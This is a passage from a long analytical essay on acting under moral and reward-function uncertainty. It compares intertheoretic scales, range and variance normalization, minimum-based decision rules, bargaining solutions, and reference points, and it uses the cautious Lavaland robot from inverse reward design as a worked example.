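In *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2019), the philosopher Stefan Riedener holds that comparisons can be correct without any such independent scale. In his view, they result from ideal deliberation, under certain epistemic norms, about what an uncertain agent ought to do. Suppose this deliberation leads to the judgement that an agent with 1% credence in the total view should create the single person. If the agent maximizes expected value, then a is at most 0.9. Riedener's account needs fewer metaphysical assumptions than a universal scale, and an agent can still get a comparison wrong by deliberating badly.

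MacAskill and colleagues argue that an earlier proposal of this type, by the philosopher Jacob Ross, explains things in the wrong order. In their example, Kate has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending money and 20% in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of it to the very poor. It seems that she should donate, but only because so much more is at stake if Singer is right, so we can't use that judgement to explain why the stakes are higher. A constructivist can answer that the norms of deliberation explain why the stakes are higher, but these norms must then lead to a scale without relying on a prior sense of the stakes.

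Structural views calculate the scale from the pattern of each theory's own values. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same maximum and minimum in each decision, and compared this to counting voters equally however strongly they feel. Structural views are attractive because they start from the sceptic's premise. A theory needs only a ranking of options and lotteries, and the method supplies the unit. With Lockhart's rule, the single person gets 1 on the average view and 0 on the total view, and the thousand people get the reverse. The weighted sum is then 0.99 for the single person and 0.01 for the thousand people, but the minimum rule gives both options 0, so they tie.

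Structural views have trouble explaining how theories really compare when the theories partly agree. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, the options are a world with no sentient creatures, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. Under both theories, a human life is worth 1, but an animal life is worth nothing under one and one half under the other.

| World | Humans only | Humans and animals | Humans and animals, rescaled to the same range |
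|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

After rescaling, a human life is worth a fifth as much to someone who also values animals. Structural views also cannot represent someone who comes to think that less and less matters. Each time he stops valuing something, such as art, whatever he still values must become more important to keep the range or spread of his utilities the same, until he values nothing.

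These objections are weaker if the method is only a way to choose what to do when no comparison between the theories exists. MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization for such cases because they think it gives each theory equal influence on the decision. They deny that it shows how the theories compare.

### Acting without comparisons

Some philosophers avoid the problem by changing the decision rule. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend My Favourite Theory. In its simplest form, an agent acts on the theory in which it has the most credence. In the example, the agent follows the average view and creates the single person, whatever the value of a. Because the rule ignores stakes, it doesn't protect against a disaster under the second most likely theory, and such protection is the main reason for considering a minimum.

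My Favourite Theory also depends on how we count theories. Suppose an agent has 30% credence in each of two slightly different versions of average utilitarianism and 40% in total utilitarianism. Its favourite theory is total utilitarianism, although it thinks some form of average utilitarianism is more likely. If every amplified version counts as a separate theory, as on the universal-scale account, the agent's credence could be divided much more finely.

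Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 to keep expected value but drop the theories. As *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes it, her agent has credences directly about how choiceworthy each option really is, and computes

Σ cr(u(x) = λ) · λ,

where λ runs over the possible degrees of choiceworthiness of option x and cr is the agent's credence. This avoids having to match one complete theory to another. But the agent still has to decide whether the thousand people might be better by 990 units or by 0.99, in a unit that makes them worse by 9 if the average view is right. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, contends that her method leaves the problem of justifying such comparisons in place, because that problem isn't specific to theories.

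### Where could a shared level come from?

Most of this debate concerns expected value, and therefore units, but the minimum rule also needs comparable levels. MacAskill and colleagues set levels aside, but they mention work by Christian Tarsney and Ron Aboodi, who use levels without units and argue for stochastic dominance. This rule favours an option if it is at least as likely as its rival to reach each level, and more likely to reach at least one. In the running example with a = 1, the single-person option is certain to reach 10, while the thousand-person option has a 1% chance of reaching 1,000 and otherwise reaches 1. Neither option dominates, so a cautious agent would need a further rule.

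A universal scale would supply levels as well as units. If options have degrees of choiceworthiness as objects have masses, we can ask which of two degrees is greater even when they belong to different theories. MacAskill and colleagues consider it meaningful to ask whether one theory gives an option greater choiceworthiness than another theory does.

Another possible source is a *neutral life*, one that is neither worth living nor worth not living. *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) describes its use as the zero of welfare in population ethics. If everyone's life is neutral, both the average and the total are 0. But adding a neutral life to a population of one person with welfare 10 leaves the total at 10 and lowers the average to 5. The total and average theories therefore share a neutral level for lives but not for choices. A theory based on duties or rights may have no reason to set its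 zero by the welfare of a life.

A threshold of permissibility applies to more theories, since most divide acts into right and wrong. MacAskill and colleagues generally count an option as permissible only if no available option is more choiceworthy. If we set the best option to 0 on every theory, each option's value becomes its shortfall from the best, and the minimum rule chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret. The table applies this to the example. Each score is the lower of the two theories' values.

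| Universe in which units match | What counts as 0 | Score of single person | Score of thousand people | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | neutral lives | 10 | 1 | single person |
| One person | best option | −990 | −9 | thousand people |
| A thousand people | neutral lives | 0.01 | 1 | thousand people |
| A thousand people | best option | −0.99 | −9 | single person |

Either zero could reasonably be the point where an option is good enough, but switching between them reverses the choice whichever unit is used. A weighted sum, which is unaffected by the zero, favors the thousand people in the first two rows and the single person in the last two.

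When each option's outcome is certain, the minimum rule needs only an order of levels, so shared grades could be enough. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, treat a scale as a set of ordered grades together with an interpretation that fixes what each grade means. If two moral theories could both grade acts as "admirable", "acceptable" or "atrocious" under the same interpretation, an agent could choose the option whose lowest grade across the theories is highest. Establishing a shared interpretation is difficult because the same word may refer to wrongs of different seriousness in different theories.

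The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested measuring wrongness by blame. MacAskill and colleagues think fitting blame would be a better measure, but they reject it too because they see no way to derive meaningful ratios of differences from it. That objection is serious for expected value, but less so for a minimum over outcomes that are certain, which requires only a ranking of blameworthiness across theories. If the options are lotteries, a numerical scale is again necessary.

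### Is a rescaling a new description or a new theory?

Doubling every utility number could mean that the stakes have doubled, or that we have halved the unit. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1977 that social choice theory treated these two cases alike. Morreau and Weymark illustrate the problem using a planner who compares two distributions of welfare between two people. The planner maximizes total welfare, but gives priority to the worse-off person if anyone falls below a threshold of, say, 30.

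| Situation | Distribution x | Distribution y | Planner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original welfare and unit | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | x |
| Everyone's welfare halves | 20, 35 | 25, 25 | y |
| Welfare still halved, recorded in units half the size | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | y |

The first and third rows contain the same numbers, but people are worse off in the third. A rule that uses only the numbers must give the same answer for both. Morreau and Weymark therefore let the rule depend on the scale too, with a separate ranking for each scale. These rankings are related so that changing only the unit never changes the choice.

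Nebel objects that this gives up the search for a single rule that works in any unit. He proposes applying the rule to quantities of welfare, such as 5 utils, instead of bare numbers. Physical laws work this way. If trees double in height every year, multiplying every tree's growing time by twelve can change which of two gardeners has the taller trees on average, but we don't infer from this that the year is a natural unit of time. The growth formula contains a constant, one year, which we can equally well write as twelve months.

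The soft-minimum's sharpness β is a constant of the same kind. Nebel discusses the Kolm–Pollak function from welfare economics, which adds up −exp(−λw) over people's welfare levels w and so ranks distributions as an equally weighted soft-minimum would. Its constant λ must be a number *per util*. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, the agent chose A at β = 0.04, but chose B after all the numbers became ten times larger. If they grew because the unit is ten times smaller, β should become 0.004 per new unit, and the agent still chooses A. If they grew because the stakes are ten times higher, β stays at 0.04 per util and the agent chooses B, as a cautious agent might well want to.

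If the candidates share a real scale, dependence on scale isn't a defect in itself. Converting one candidate's units is harmless as long as we convert them back before comparing. Replacing that candidate with an amplified version changes the facts, and a rule that never responded to such a change would ignore real differences in stakes. Range and variance normalization do ignore them, because they turn both of Sophie's new theories into the same function. The agent's difficulty is finding out which scale is correct. A constructivist can give a similar account by replacing the independent fact with the agent's ideal judgement, but would have to explain what happens if two careful agents arrive at different scales.

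If the sceptics are right, Nebel's quantities make the problem worse for the minimum rule. Two incomparable values have no defined minimum, just as a mass is neither greater than, less than nor equal to a length. Average and total utilitarianism come close to this case. Total welfare is measured in utils and average welfare in utils per person, so converting between them requires a number of people, which is the population size we had to pick at the start.

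Every separate rescaling of a candidate would then be a new description of the same facts, and a rule should ignore all of them. Nebel recalls that in social choice, if such a rule must also rank two distributions using only people's welfare in them, and prefer any distribution that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it must be a *serial dictatorship*, in which one person's welfare decides and a second person's matters only if the first is equally well off either way. For an agent with several candidate utility functions, the obvious dictator is the one with the highest credence, which leads back to something like My Favourite Theory. The weighted sum, the minimum and the soft-minimum all fail to ignore separate rescalings. Structural normalizations ignore them without creating a dictator, but only because they set the scale using the rest of the option set, or some wider distribution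 of options, as well as the two options under comparison.

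## What happens when each candidate is scaled by its range or its spread?

Over a finite set of options, every utility function has a lowest and a highest value. A structural normalization can use these two values as a thermometer maker uses the freezing and boiling points of water. *Range normalization* replaces u_i(x) with

(u_i(x) − min u_i) / (max u_i − min u_i),

which gives each candidate's worst option 0 and its best option 1. In the example with options A, B and C, u1 has the values 10, 6 and 2, a range of 8, and u2 has the values 1, 4 and 6, a range of 5.

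| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1, normalized | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| u2, normalized | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The minimum rule chooses B. Shifting or stretching either candidate beforehand makes no difference, because the subtractions cancel any offset and the division cancels any scale factor. B now also has the highest sum, 1.1 against 1 for each of the other two, whereas A had the highest before scaling. With equal credences, the soft-minimum chooses B at every sharpness.

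Setting each candidate's best option to 0 and its worst to −1 gives the same ranking as setting them to 1 and 0, since every value falls by 1. Each value is then minus the option's regret under that candidate, divided by the candidate's range, so the agent is also minimizing its worst scaled regret. Without the division, moving the zero from the worst option to the best would lower each candidate's values by its own range, which could change the choice because a minimum depends on the candidates' levels as well as their units.

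The drawback is that a candidate counts for just as much when little is at stake as when a lot is. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, recall an objection from the 1950s that range normalization makes gambles with $1 at stake as important for a rich person as for a poor one. Something similar can happen with candidates. Suppose a third candidate takes values between 0 and 1,000 across all the decisions the agent might face, but gives A, B and C the values 500, 500 and 501. Normalizing over these three options turns the values into 0, 0 and 1. Every option is now the worst under some candidate, so all three score 0 and tie under the minimum rule. If leximin breaks the tie, C wins instead of B because of a difference of a thousandth of the third candidate's full range.

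Fleurbaey and Zuber also object to how range normalization treats attitudes to risk. If two people value money between the same lowest and highest amounts, it gives the more risk-averse person a higher utility at every amount in between. They find this counterintuitive because risk aversion seems more like a burden. Under a minimum, the more risk-averse candidate can also lose all influence on the choice. Suppose one candidate values amounts from £0 to £100 in proportion, and another values them by their square roots. After normalization, a certain £40 gets 0.4 from the first and 0.63 from the second, while a coin toss between £0 and £100 gets 0.5 from both. The minimum rule chooses the coin toss, even though the risk-averse candidate ranks the certain £40 higher, because that candidate's value is never the lower of the two.

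### From bargaining to relative egalitarianism

A minimum over scaled gains has a history in bargaining theory. In the solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975, two parties start from a *disagreement point*, the utilities d_i they get if they fail to agree. Let b_i be the most that party i can get from any agreement that leaves the other party no worse off than disagreement would. The parties should choose the agreement with the highest value of

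min_i (u_i(x) − d_i) / (b_i − d_i).

Kalai and Smorodinsky's bargaining solution is the minimum rule after range normalization if disagreement would leave both parties with their worst outcomes. It also allows lotteries. In the running example, the parties would choose B with probability 10/11 and A with probability 1/11. This gives both candidates an expected value of 6/11, or about 0.55, slightly better than the minimum of 0.5 from B alone.

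In *On relative egalitarianism*, Sprumont (2012) identifies the central condition behind this solution. If new agreements become possible but the parties' highest and lowest utilities stay the same, neither party's utility should fall. This is reasonable if the new agreements come from having more to share. But John Roemer's work showed that the same set of utilities could also arise because the parties' preferences have changed, and then it is meaningless to ask whether someone has more utility than before.

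Sprumont therefore works with preferences over lotteries instead of sets of utilities. His rule, *relative egalitarianism*, applies leximin to range-normalized utilities. He proves that it is the only rule that meets five conditions. The first two are that an option ranks higher if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and that the ranking doesn't depend on who holds which preferences. Separability requires that people who are indifferent between two options not affect how society ranks them. Preference for compromise applies when people disagree about which of two options is better, and everybody ranks a third option above the one they like less and no higher than the one they like more. Society must then rank the third option at least as high as one of the other two. Independence of inessential expansions requires that adding options not change the ranking of the old ones, as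 long as nobody's best or worst option changes.

This result is unusual because it starts without any utility numbers and derives both the rule and the scale from its conditions. Even without separability, the conditions require society to prefer the option with the higher range-normalized minimum whenever the two minimums differ. An agent that accepted these conditions for its candidates would have an argument for a range-normalized minimum that assumed no prior comparison between the candidates.

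Two of the conditions are hard to accept on those terms. Preference for compromise is a very strong condition. In the running example, A's normalized values are 1 and 0 and C's are 0 and 1. A further option worth 0.01 under both candidates counts as a compromise, so it must rank at least as high as one of A and C, even though switching to it from A lowers u1 by 0.99 and raises u2 by only 0.01. Independence of inessential expansions fixes the 0–1 scale, and Sprumont sees no compelling ethical reason to insist on it. He defends it mainly as a practical convenience and calls the restriction to best and worst outcomes somewhat ad hoc.

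*Relative utilitarianism* adds up the same normalized utilities instead of taking their minimum. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if every person's preferences and society's own preferences fit expected utility theory, and society follows everyone's preferences where they don't conflict, then society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities. In *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) build on this theorem by adding an impartiality condition that makes the weights equal. When two people disagree about two lotteries with equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, society should be indifferent too.

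Scaling by range measures strength of preference by the change in a person's chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst. Moving from A to B raises u2 by the equivalent of 60 percentage points in that chance and lowers u1 by the equivalent of 50, so the sum favours the move. Karni and Weymark describe the choice of this measure as a normative judgement, and they accept that it treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if those capacities differ.

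Sprumont's main objection to the sum is that, when two people have opposite preferences over two outcomes, the sum is no higher for a coin toss than for giving one of them their way. Their normalized utilities add up to 1 in either case. The minimum is higher for the coin toss because each person has a chance of getting their way. This objection is about fairness to people, and a candidate utility function has no claim to a fair chance. An agent that tosses a coin between two opposed candidates still ends up taking the worst option under one of them, as it would have without the coin.

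The sum does provide one guarantee that requires no comparison between candidates. Aziz considers an outcome whose normalized sum is at least a fraction α of the maximum. No other outcome has utilities that, when multiplied by α, are at least as high for every candidate and higher for at least one. This remains true however we rescale each candidate's utilities, as long as their zeros stay fixed. The guarantee limits how much the agent can lose by every candidate's standard at once, but it doesn't help the agent choose between options on which the candidates conflict.

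### Equal stakes in every decision

Lockhart applied range normalization to moral theories under the name "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". Sepielli replied that the principle was arbitrary, as MacAskill and colleagues recount. Even if we want to treat theories equally, why equalize the distance from the worst option to the best rather than from the average to the best? Amartya Sen had raised a similar doubt about normalizing people's utilities in 1970. He pointed out that we could instead set each person's worst option to 0 and the sum of that person's utilities across all options to 1, which equalizes the distance from the worst option to the average.

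A more practical objection is that Lockhart's rule changes the exchange rate between two theories from one decision to the next. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* credits Sepielli with showing that an agent following the rule can therefore knowingly choose a course of action that is worse than an available alternative under every theory it takes seriously.

For example, suppose an agent has equal credence in three theories and faces three deals in turn. Each deal gains 1 on two theories and loses 10 on the third, and a different theory loses each time. If each theory's utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1 within each decision, accepting scores 1, 1 and 0, and refusing scores 0, 0 and 1. Both the sum and leximin favour accepting, so the agent takes all three deals and loses a total of 8 on every theory.

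Normalizing over complete plans would have prevented this. There are eight plans, and each theory's values for them run from −10 to 2. Refusing all three deals scores 0.83 under every theory, and accepting all three scores 0.17. Of the eight plans, refusing everything has both the highest minimum and the highest sum.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord) calls a method *narrow* if it normalizes within each decision and *broad* if it normalizes across all of them. Under a broad method, a choice about whether to lie can matter a lot to a Kantian and little to a utilitarian. Broad methods are also much harder to apply, because the agent has to know roughly where its current options lie among all those it might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they want a standard for what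 is correct to do, not a procedure that people could follow.

### Equal variance and the equal-say argument

Variance normalization replaces u_i(x) with

(u_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i,

where μ_i is the candidate's mean over the options and σ_i is its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If the three options in the running example are equally likely, u1 has mean 6 and standard deviation 3.27, and u2 has mean 3.67 and standard deviation 2.05.

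| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1, normalized | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| u2, normalized | −1.30 | 0.16 | 1.14 |
| Lowest value | −1.30 | 0 | −1.22 |

B wins again, under both the sum and the minimum. With so few options, scaling by range is nearly equivalent to scaling by standard deviation. The range of u1 is 1.60 times that of u2, and its standard deviation is 1.59 times as large.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer Sepielli's charge of arbitrariness with the *principle of equal say*, which holds that two theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. MacAskill and colleagues grant that nobody can be unfair to a theory in the way they can to a person, but they still want neutrality between theories that can't be compared.

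They argue that range normalization fails this test when one theory puts nearly all options into two classes and another has a few extreme outliers. In their example, an agent has 1% credence in an absolute prohibition on lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save the agent's family. After range normalization, lying is as bad on the first theory as going from the best possible world to the worst is on the second. If the family has four members, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, the lie gains only 4 parts in 20 billion of the utilitarian range. A credence of one in five billion in the prohibition is therefore enough to rule out lying.

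Variance normalization shrinks the two-class theory relative to the one with outliers, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want. Whether it shrinks it enough depends on the distribution of options. If half of all options involve a forbidden act, the gap between forbidden and permitted is 2 standard deviations. The agent should then lie if

0.99 × 4/s > 0.01 × 2,

where s is the standard deviation of the utilitarian theory, measured in lives. This requires s to be below about 200. If only 1% of options involve a forbidden act, the gap widens to about 10 standard deviations and s must be below 40. A theory that forbids something rare therefore gains weight under this method, and a utilitarian theory that covers national policies as well as private ones could easily have a larger s. Variance improves on range in this example without necessarily saving the family.

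Beyond such cases, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two formal arguments. The first measures a theory's say by its distance from a theory that is indifferent between all options. With n options, a utility function is a point in n-dimensional space, and the indifferent functions form a line through the origin. The ordinary distance from a point to this line is

√(Σ (u(x) − μ)²) = √n × σ.

The paper omits the factor √n, but this doesn't matter when every theory covers the same options, because equal distances then require equal standard deviations. For u1, the distance is √32, or 5.66, which is √3 times the standard deviation of 3.27.

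This argument depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the absolute differences along each axis, it leads us to equalize theories' average distances from the median option. If we take the largest difference along any axis, it leads to range normalization, because the nearest indifferent function then lies halfway between a theory's best and worst values. Range normalization therefore also gives theories equal say under that measure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider ordinary distance the most natural choice, partly because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that it isn't obviously correct.

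The second argument comes from voting theory. Suppose we don't yet know how credence will be divided between theories, and we add a tiny amount to theory T. This changes the ranking of two options only if they were almost level. The chance of that is proportional to the gap between the options on T, because a larger gap can overturn a larger lead. When the ranking does change, the improvement by T's own standard equals the gap. The expected benefit to T is therefore proportional to the square of the gap. Adding up the squares over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. If we counted only the chance of changing the decision, we would get the average absolute gap instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the size of the improvement should count too, and they prefer variance because it is the only method that both arguments support.

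### A minimum also needs a zero

Both arguments assume that the agent maximizes a credence-weighted sum, so adding a constant to a candidate utility function doesn't change the agent's choice. The paper therefore treats setting the means to 0 as a convenience. Doing so turns the scaled utilities into standard scores.

Under the minimum rule, equal variance doesn't ensure equal influence. Adding 10 to the normalized u2 would leave its variance at 1 but remove all its influence, as it did with the original numbers. The voting argument doesn't apply either, because a small increase in a theory's credence never changes a minimum.

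The next example has two candidates and four options, P, Q, R and S. Candidate v1 gives the options the values 4, 10, 10 and 0, and v2 gives them 4, 3, 1 and 8. R and S don't win under the minimum rule with any of the normalizations below, so the table gives scores only for P and Q.

| Unit | Zero | Score of P | Score of Q | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| range | worst option | 0.40 | 0.29 | P |
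| range | best option | −0.60 | −0.71 | P |
| range | mean | −0.20 | −0.14 | Q |
| standard deviation | worst option | 0.94 | 0.78 | P |
| standard deviation | best option | −1.57 | −1.96 | P |
| standard deviation | mean | −0.47 | −0.39 | Q |

The choice between range and standard deviation makes no difference here, but the choice of zero does. Summing the utilities selects Q in all six rows. If an agent takes a minimum and adopts variance normalization because of the equal-say argument, that argument supports its choice of unit but not its choice of zero.

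Setting the mean to 0 also makes the minimum rule more sensitive to the distribution of options. In the running example, suppose A has probability 0.8 and B and C have 0.1 each. The means move towards A's values, to 8.8 for u1 and 1.8 for u2. A's score rises to −0.48 and B's falls to −1.09, so the minimum rule switches from B to A, while the sum still chooses B.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest taking the distribution from the agent's prior credences over options, those it has before it learns anything. If the agent used its current credences, each new decision or piece of evidence would change the relative weight of its moral theories.

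### The value of control over a random choice

The mean would be a better-motivated zero if a random choice were a meaningful baseline. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, long favoured *mean-max normalization*, which sets the mean to 0 and the best option to 1:

(u_i(x) − μ_i) / (max u_i − μ_i).

In the running example, u1 becomes 1, 0 and −1, u2 becomes −1.14, 0.14 and 1, and the minimum rule chooses B.

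In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong interprets several normalizations in terms of how much of its own utility an agent would give up for a particular advantage. Suppose a random process is about to choose among the options. An agent with utility function u_i would give up as much as max u_i − μ_i elsewhere to take over the choice, and mean-max normalization makes this amount the same for every candidate. Range normalization does the same for the amount the agent would give up to take control from an adversary who wants to minimize u_i. For the average absolute gap, the amount is what the agent would give up to exchange the worse of two randomly drawn outcomes for the better. Variance has no such interpretation, because it depends on squared utilities.

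These values of control explain what each method equalizes, but they don't put the candidates on a common scale. Each value is in its candidate's own units, and we still have to decide that control is worth the same to all of them. One could also doubt that the random process and the nemesis are equally relevant to a decision in which neither will take part.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject mean-max normalization because it scales a utility function and its mirror image differently. For example, with ten equally likely options, one candidate could assign 1 to nine of them and 0 to the last, a disaster, while another assigns 0 to nine and 1 to the last, a jackpot. The distance from mean to best is 0.1 for the first candidate and 0.9 for the second, so the method stretches the first nine times as much. With both means set to 0, the disaster scores −9, while the nine ordinary options under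 the jackpot candidate score −0.11. Normalizing by variance or range scales both candidates by the same amount.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they see no reason to treat rare, very bad outcomes differently from rare, very good ones. Mean-max gives extra weight to a candidate because disasters are rare under it, not because they are severe. If half the options were disasters, they would score −1 instead of −9. An agent that uses a minimum to avoid disasters may therefore have less reason to favor mean-max than it thinks.

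In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong later observes that the random choice depends on how we label and count the options, that it includes options that would never be best under any candidate, and that it isn't clear how to draw at random from an infinite set. He replaces it with a *random dictator*, which draws one candidate with probabilities equal to the agent's credences and follows that candidate's best policy. He then divides each utility function by the difference between its value under its own best policy and its value under the random dictator.

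With even credences in the running example, the random dictator chooses A half the time and C half the time. Its expected utility is 6 under u1, which is 4 below the best value, and 3.5 under u2, which is 2.5 below the best value. Using these shortfalls as the units gives a ratio of 1.6, the same as with range normalization, and B has the highest sum. If we also put the zero at the random dictator's value, B wins under the minimum rule.

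The method is collective, and Armstrong points out that it can count credence twice. With credences of 90% for u1 and 10% for u2, the random dictator usually follows u1, so u1 falls short of its best by 0.8 and u2 by 4.5. Dividing by these amounts scales u1 up relative to u2, and the weighted sum then also multiplies u1 by 0.9. On range-normalized utilities, u1 ends up with 81 times the weight of u2 instead of 9 times.

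A minimum otherwise ignores credence, so a unit that depends on credence can be an advantage. With the zero at the random dictator's value, A now scores −0.11, B −4 and C −9, and the agent chooses A, the best option under the more credible candidate. But A is the worst option under u2, so the agent has given up much of the protection that a minimum was supposed to provide.

### Unbounded, indifferent and innumerable

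Range normalization fails if a candidate has no best or worst option. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that this happens in ordinary economic models, where consumption can rise without limit. Sepielli considered saving Lockhart's principle by equalizing the best and worst conceivable values across theories but, as Tarsney reports, recognized that this can't work for theories without a maximum or minimum, which include most forms of consequentialism.

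An arbitrary cap makes the formula usable again, but it can have opposite effects under different rules. Suppose a candidate counts happy lives from 0 up to ten billion, and ordinary options involve at most a million. Their normalized values are all at most 0.0001. The differences between them hardly affect a sum, but this candidate will set the minimum almost everywhere because its values are the lowest. If the candidate instead counts lives of suffering, from minus ten billion up to 0, ordinary options all score at least 0.9999 and the candidate almost never sets the minimum. Raising the cap strengthens both effects. Mean-max normalization also needs a best option, and the random dictator needs a best policy for every candidate.

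Variance normalization can handle many unbounded theories, which MacAskill and colleagues count as an advantage over range normalization, but it can't handle all of them. Suppose a candidate gives the value 2^k to a share (3/4)(1/4)^k of the options, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its mean is 1.5, but every k adds 3/4 to the average square, so its variance is infinite. The average absolute gap between two options is still finite because the mean is finite. If the mean is infinite as well, none of these measures of spread exists.

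A candidate that is indifferent between all options has a range and variance of 0, so the formulas divide by 0. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave its utility function unchanged, which is harmless under a sum or a soft-minimum because the candidate adds the same term for every option. Under a plain minimum, if the candidate's constant value is low enough, it is the minimum for every option, so all the options tie. If we subtract its mean, its value is 0 for every option, and the minimum can't distinguish between options that are above average under all the other candidates. Sprumont sets the utility of a completely indifferent person to 1, the top of the range, so that it never lowers the minimum. With a random dictator, every policy is best for an indifferent candidate, so the baseline depends on how the agent breaks the tie.

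The random dictator can also require division by 0 when a candidate has preferences. If the best policies of all the other candidates are also best under u_i, then u_i loses nothing under the random dictator. Armstrong's solution is to give u_i priority by having the agent consider only policies that are best under u_i and use the remaining candidates to choose among them.

An agent often can't list its options because there are too many possible texts or plans. Range normalization then requires a search for the best and worst option under each candidate. The random-dictator method requires a search only for each candidate's best option, plus every candidate's evaluation of the others' best options. Variance normalization requires a distribution to sample from, and mean-max normalization requires both a search and a sample.

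Sampling works badly when rare options matter most. Suppose the utilities of ordinary options have a standard deviation of 1 under some candidate, but one option in a million is a catastrophe with a utility 1,000 below the rest. The true standard deviation is about 1.4. A sample of 1,000 options has a 0.1% chance of including a catastrophe. The agent estimates a standard deviation of about 1 if the sample has no catastrophe and about 32 if it has one.

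## What happens when every candidate is measured from a reference point?

Range and variance normalization calculate each candidate's zero from that candidate's own values. We can instead pick a *reference point*, meaning an option, outcome or behaviour, and give it the value 0 under every candidate. We do this by subtracting the reference point's value under each candidate from all of that candidate's values. In the example with options A, B and C, any of the three could be the reference point.

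| Reference | u1 for A, B, C | u2 for A, B, C | Lowest values | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, −4, −8 | 0, 3, 5 | 0, −4, −8 | A |
| B | 4, 0, −4 | −3, 0, 2 | −3, 0, −4 | B |
| C | 8, 4, 0 | −5, −2, 0 | −5, −2, 0 | C |

If the reference is an available option, it scores exactly 0 under every candidate. Another option can beat the reference only if its lowest value is above 0, which means every candidate must rank that option higher. A single candidate that ranks the option below the reference can therefore keep the agent at the reference, even if the difference is slight and the agent has almost no credence in that candidate. Since u1 and u2 rank A, B and C in opposite orders, whichever of the three we pick as the reference wins.

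This veto doesn't depend on the candidates' units. Multiplying a candidate by a positive number changes the size of a gain or loss relative to the reference but not its sign, so an agent can decide whether to leave the reference without comparing the candidates' scales. Units matter again when several options beat the reference. Suppose doing nothing is a fourth option, worth 0 under both candidates in the original numbers. A, B and C then all beat it, and the choice among them depends on u2's scale as before.

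The soft-minimum replaces the veto with a limit on losses. Write d_i for an option's gain over the reference under candidate i, with losses counted as negative gains. The option beats the reference if

Σ w_i exp(−β d_i) < 1.

Each term must then be below 1, so an option that loses d under a candidate with weight w can win only if d is less than log(1/w)/β. At β = 1, an option can't win if it loses more than about 4.6 units under a candidate with 1% credence. Large enough gains under the other candidates can make up for a smaller loss.

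With C as the reference in the running example, the agent picks A when the sharpness β is below about 0.03, B when β is between about 0.03 and 0.24, and C when β is higher. With A as the reference, it picks A at every β. Under the soft-minimum, adding a constant to a candidate utility function has the same effect as changing the agent's credence in it, so changing the reference changes the agent's effective credences. Moving the reference from B to A raises u2 by 7 relative to u1, which at β = 1 has the same effect as dividing the odds on u2 by about 1,100.

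### A robot that has never seen lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a cautious robot that moves around a grid called Lavaland. Its training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps are 5% lava. The robot assumes that the designer chose her reward function because it led to good behaviour on the training map. A function that penalizes lava and one that rewards it would have led to the same behaviour there, so the robot has no reason to favour either. The functions it samples therefore vary much more in the reward they give lava than in the rewards they give dirt and grass. The robot plans for the worst of these functions, so it goes around the lava.

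The robot also faced harder tests. In one, two sensors agreed about every cell on the training map, but on the test map one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot headed for a cell that both sensors read as the target. In another, the robot had only 50 noisy measurements of each cell and no lava indicator. It still avoided lava when the designer's reward was a linear function of those measurements, but did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target.

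All of this depends on where the reward functions have their zeros. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting the training features by a constant does not change the robot's beliefs about the reward functions. But a shift can change the robot's plans, as the earlier two-action example showed. The designer's function is therefore evidence about which reward functions are plausible, but not about how to align their zeros.

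Suppose two sampled functions both assign 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass, but one assigns 2 to lava and the other assigns it −2. The table shows the lower of the two values for each kind of cell.

| Cell | Original zero | Dirt at 0 | Lava at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Dirt | 0.1 | 0 | −1.9 |
| Grass | −0.2 | −0.3 | −2.2 |
| Lava | −2 | −2.1 | 0 |

When lava is set to 0, the two functions agree only on lava. Lava then has the highest score on the map, so a robot that adds up these scores over a fixed number of steps will seek it out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards are relative and need a reference point, and they compare three ways of providing one.

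### The three offsets they tried

One option is to assign the robot's initial state the value 0 under every sampled function. A robot that is very unsure about its surroundings then tries to stay where it is. Another option is to assign 0 to the average features the robot would encounter if it maximized the designer's function on the training map. When unsure, the robot then tries to behave as it would have in training.

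The remaining offset subtracts from each reward function the logarithm of a normalizing constant,

c_i = log ∫ exp(r_i(ξ)) dξ,

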